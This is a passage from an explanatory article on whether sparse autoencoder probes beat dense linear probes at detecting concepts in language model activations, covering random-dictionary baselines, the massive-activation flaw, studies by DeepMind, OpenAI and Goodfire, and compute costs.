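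A reader of their post described a subtler mismatch, in which the model's concept of harm is close to the benchmark's but not identical. Suppose the two match on 95% of texts. A latent that captured the model's concept perfectly would be 95% accurate on the benchmark, while a dense probe that learned a small correction might reach 97%. The SAE probe would lose even though the SAE had found exactly what it was meant to find. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

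If the dictionary is at fault, a probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation can help to show how. That probe draws on every latent, so it splits the SAE probe's deficit into two parts:

dense − k-sparse = (dense − reconstruction) + (reconstruction − k-sparse)

Suppose the dense probe has an AUROC of 0.95, the reconstruction probe 0.92 and the k-sparse probe 0.85. The first drop, of 0.03, comes from information the SAE lost, which clearly counts against the dictionary. The further drop of 0.07 comes from using only k latents and is harder to interpret. The concept may be a blend, the SAE may have split it among many latents, or the selection rule may have picked the wrong ones. Smith and colleagues' reconstruction probes lost accuracy on unfamiliar data, so missing information explains at least part of their result.

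The third step can fail even with a perfect dictionary. Such a dictionary would have latents for accidental clues as well as for harm, and limiting how many latents a probe uses doesn't make it more likely to use the right ones. Sam Marks, who wrote the study of truth directions with Tegmark, expects that probes on a complete and fully understandable set of latents might still not generalise much better than dense probes. On this view, the experiments test the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise accept that the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. They would like to see the test repeated on small models trained on board games, where researchers know the true features.

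### How much weight a loss deserves

If a dense probe beats a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in a fair test, the probe is the better choice of detector for that task, whatever the reason for the SAE's loss. How strongly the loss suggests that SAEs don't find the model's concepts depends on how often an SAE that did find them would lose the same test.

Suppose a researcher thinks a dictionary is equally likely to be good or poor, and that a poor one would lose to a simple probe 90% of the time. If a good one would lose only 20% of the time, a loss lowers the probability that the dictionary is good from 50% to 18%. If a good one would lose 70% of the time, as someone who agreed with Marks might say, the probability falls only to 44%. Testing on more datasets helps less than it seems to, because if sparse probing is a poor way to judge dictionaries, that is probably true on most datasets.

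Neel Nanda, who co-wrote both the Smith et al. and Kantamneni et al. studies, gave more weight to the size of the gap in the exchange with Marks. Nanda would have accepted a score slightly below the dense probe's, but took a large gap to mean that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. Nanda left open whether the SAEs were bad or the model had no real concept of harmful intent, but argued that in either case a tool that fails on a task people care about is less useful in practice.

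### Why Google DeepMind's team moved on, and the replies

Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that their team was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The team found its probing results disheartening, but wouldn't have changed direction because of them alone. It also pointed to other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and to known faults in the latents. For example, weak activations of a latent often seem to have no clear meaning, and in "feature absorption" a general latent stays inactive on cases where a more specific latent activates instead. SAEs had succeeded mostly on narrow tasks with simple concepts, such as whether a piece of text is a regular expression (a pattern used to search text). The team reasoned that convincing successes should be easier to find if SAEs were a big step forward.

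This argument is stronger than one based on any single loss, because steering and unlearning don't depend on the same assumptions as sparse probing. But it is mainly about where to spend research time. The team kept SAEs as a tool for exploration and said it was very hard to tell which of the SAEs' flaws were fixable.

Tom McGrath, a co-author of Goodfire's work with Rakuten, replied that unsupervised learning is the only way to learn something new. On that view, a probe's higher score on labelled concepts doesn't count against using SAEs for discovery. Nanda agreed that discovery was promising but noted that people had originally hoped SAEs would also represent concepts crisply and, ideally, break activations down completely. Marks agreed with another reply that compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look at data but usually worse than a supervised method once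 someone has a hypothesis.

Marks sees most of the value of interpretability in a different situation, where people know about an unwanted clue but have no data that separates it from the concept they want. Marks and colleagues had a classifier that predicted professions from biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed that reliance by picking out gender-related latents by hand, without gender labels. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well on the same task, and Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive. Another commenter doubted that the situation would arise often, since anyone willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could collect better data instead. A fair comparison for this use would therefore allow the same number of hours for each method, and let the hours for the dense probe be used to collect new data.

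### Random dictionaries as a lower baseline

A high score is also weaker evidence for an SAE than it looks, because a large enough set of random directions will include some that detect the concept by chance. Suppose activations vary equally in all of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions and a dense probe classifies 98% of texts correctly. The best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.09 with the probe's direction and an accuracy of about 57%. But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If nearly all the variation were in 100 dimensions, the best cosine would be about 0.4 and the accuracy about 79%. A few labelled texts are enough to find such a direction, and it would also work on new texts.

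Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this lower baseline by training SAEs with some parts fixed at random values:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent's decoder direction stays at its random starting value, and the encoder trains normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
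- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine when latents are active stay random, and only the thresholds and decoder train.

They trained all versions on the same 500 million tokens. They then fitted k-sparse probes with one or five latents. These are the accuracies for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, averaged over three training runs (0.5 is chance):

| Activations | Latents | Trained SAE | Best frozen version | Frozen encoder |
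|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 5 | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 1 | 0.806 | 0.758 | 0.722 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 5 | 0.900 | 0.829 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 1 | 0.766 | 0.752 | 0.713 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 5 | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.798 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen versions match trained SAEs, but some of their results don't support this. For a single latent at layer 12, the difference of 0.029 is not statistically significant and is about one standard deviation of the trained SAE's scores between runs. With five latents at layer 19, however, the trained SAE misclassifies 100 texts in 1,000, while the best frozen version misclassifies 171. Choosing the highest scorer of five frozen versions also slightly inflates the frozen score.

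The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for detection, because a probe uses the encoder's output but not the decoder. An SAE with a frozen decoder still learns when each latent should be active, so its latents are not random detectors. Trained SAEs score 0.05 to 0.08 higher than frozen-encoder SAEs with one latent, and 0.08 to 0.12 higher with five. The trained SAEs therefore learned something useful for detection, though frozen-encoder SAEs achieve much of the same lead over chance.

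Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them very common. The fourth type recovered 43%. Because the true features are known, these results are more direct evidence of a poor dictionary than a loss to a probe is. However, real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than synthetic ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

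With a baseline below and a dense probe above, an SAE probe's score has a position between the two:

position = (SAE probe − random baseline) / (dense probe − random baseline)

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports accuracy on four text classification tasks. On Gemma-2-9B, the average is 86.4% for a dense probe, 79.8% for 20 selected latents and 47.1% for 20 latents picked at random, so the selected latents close 83% of the gap between the random latents and the dense probe. However, picking latents at random from a trained SAE is a weak baseline because it doesn't use the labels. If 20 latents selected with labels from a frozen-encoder SAE scored 70%, the trained SAE's selected latents would close only 60% of the gap between that baseline and the dense probe.

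### Whether better SAEs close the gap

If SAE probes lose because current SAEs are poor, better SAEs should narrow the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all with about 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each design, they used the sparsity level with the best average test AUROC. Newer designs did slightly better with 16 latents, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the differences among designs were much larger than the improvement. Most of these designs were meant to reconstruct activations more accurately from few latents, and progress on that goal apparently did little for detection.

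*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, identifies a specific flaw and repairs it. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, a few coordinates are so large that 70% to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE can then appear to reconstruct activations almost perfectly by getting that one direction right. If the direction accounts for a share s of the variance, then

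unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − s)

On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction. They also rebuilt that direction from different latents in each training run. In the worst affected models, about 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in a second run.

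The repair is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared in another run rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. Reconstruction of the other directions improved too, by up to a third. The probes hardly changed:

| Model | Dense probe | 20 latents, standard SAE | 20 latents, repaired SAE | 100 latents, standard SAE |
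|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.0% | 75.1% | 74.8% | 79.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 83.9% | 78.8% | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.2% | 78.9% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 79.4% | 79.3% | 83.3% |

All these probes use averages over the first 64 tokens, so the dense probe has no advantage in its input. Across eight models, the repair changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point. Using 100 latents instead of 20 added 3 to 4 points in the four models shown, which suggests that the limit on k explains more of the gap than this flaw does.

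The dense probes also show that the repair made so little difference because the dominant direction carried almost no information about these labels. Removing that direction from the raw activations left the probes' accuracy almost unchanged, and a probe that used only that direction scored 38% to 40%, barely above chance. An SAE's dictionary can therefore have a serious flaw even when its sparse probing score is good.

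### SAE probes that beat a tuned baseline

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, report one of the stronger results in favour of SAE probes. At OpenAI, they trained probes on GPT-4o's activations to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and positive film reviews. Their SAE probes took each latent's maximum activation over the text and used the best 1,000 of about 512,000 latents. Given enough training data, these probes did better than dense probes on the first three tasks.

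The dense probe was a logistic regression with a tuned L2 penalty, trained on the last token's activations at a layer three-quarters of the way through the model. Tillman and Mossing also tried the coordinate-wise maximum and the average of normalised activations, but both made the dense probe worse. They didn't try attention pooling or the maximum of a dense probe's token scores. Their results therefore show that the SAE probes were better than a tuned dense probe, but not that they were better than the strongest dense probes that can use the whole text.

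Two of their other results suggest that pooling explains much of the win. SAE probes did much worse when they used only the last token. They did just as well when the maximum of each latent was taken before the encoder set small values to zero, so the sparsity that distinguishes an SAE wasn't needed at that stage. Without it, the method simply takes the maximum along each of a large set of directions. Testing a frozen-encoder SAE with the same pooling would show how much the learned directions contributed.

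On film reviews with little training data, the pooled SAE probe did worse than the dense probe, apparently because the sentiment is concentrated in the last token. To test probes on unfamiliar data, Tillman and Mossing trained them on English or on one type of message and tested them on the other type, for both harassment and violence. In two of the four cases, SAE probes did worse on the new data than last-token dense probes that were equally accurate on familiar data.

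Goodfire tried a wider range of dense probes in its work with Rakuten. The probes marked each token that belonged to a name, address, phone number or email address, so none had to pool tokens into a score for a whole text. For both raw activations and latents, the team tried logistic regression, random forests (which average many decision trees) and XGBoost, then kept the best classifier for each. It also trained attention probes on both kinds of input and searched extensively over their settings. The SAE probe with a random forest found more of the personal information in real customer messages than any other probe.

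This is the best case so far for an SAE probe against a varied set of baselines, but it has limits. Goodfire measured recall and F1, which depend on the threshold as well as on how well a probe ranks tokens. The dense probe may have ranked tokens well but had a badly placed threshold after the shift from synthetic to real data. On data like the training data, SAE probes led on Japanese and mixed-language text but not on English. Goodfire had trained the SAE on unlabelled text in both languages. This may have helped with Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support.

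DeBERTa, a much smaller language model finetuned for the task, found as many exact matches as the SAE probe and more partial ones, so the SAE probe outperformed the other probes but was not the best detector overall. Its advantage over the other probes may not be typical of the task either. Show notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell, list personal information among the tasks where SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations.

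### What an SAE probe costs

Like a dense probe, an SAE probe needs labelled examples, unless someone selects its latents by their descriptions. It would reduce labelling costs if it reached the same accuracy with fewer examples, but Kantamneni and colleagues found no average benefit at any training size.

Training the SAE is the main extra cost, and it varies widely. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one Nvidia A100 chip, which would cost $24 at $2 an hour. Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on about 144 billion tokens, nearly 300 times as many. They also used more latents and had to run a larger model.

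The compute an SAE probe needs depends on how much of the encoder it has to run. Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 coordinates, so a dense probe does 3,584 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 9 billion for the model itself. An SAE probe with 16 latents needs about 57,000 if it computes only those latents, which works when each latent has its own fixed threshold. If the SAE instead keeps only the highest values on each token, the probe has to compute every latent to identify them. That takes about 59 million multiplications per token with 16,000 latents, less than 1% of the model's total, but nearly 4 billion with a million latents, or roughly 40%.

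Goodfire estimates that its SAE probe cost a tenth as much as having GPT-5 Mini judge each text, and a five-hundredth as much as using Claude Opus 4.1, for comparable accuracy, even though Goodfire had to run a separate 8-billion-parameter model to get the activations. A dense probe on that model would save just as much, so the savings are a reason to use probes in general rather than SAEs in particular.
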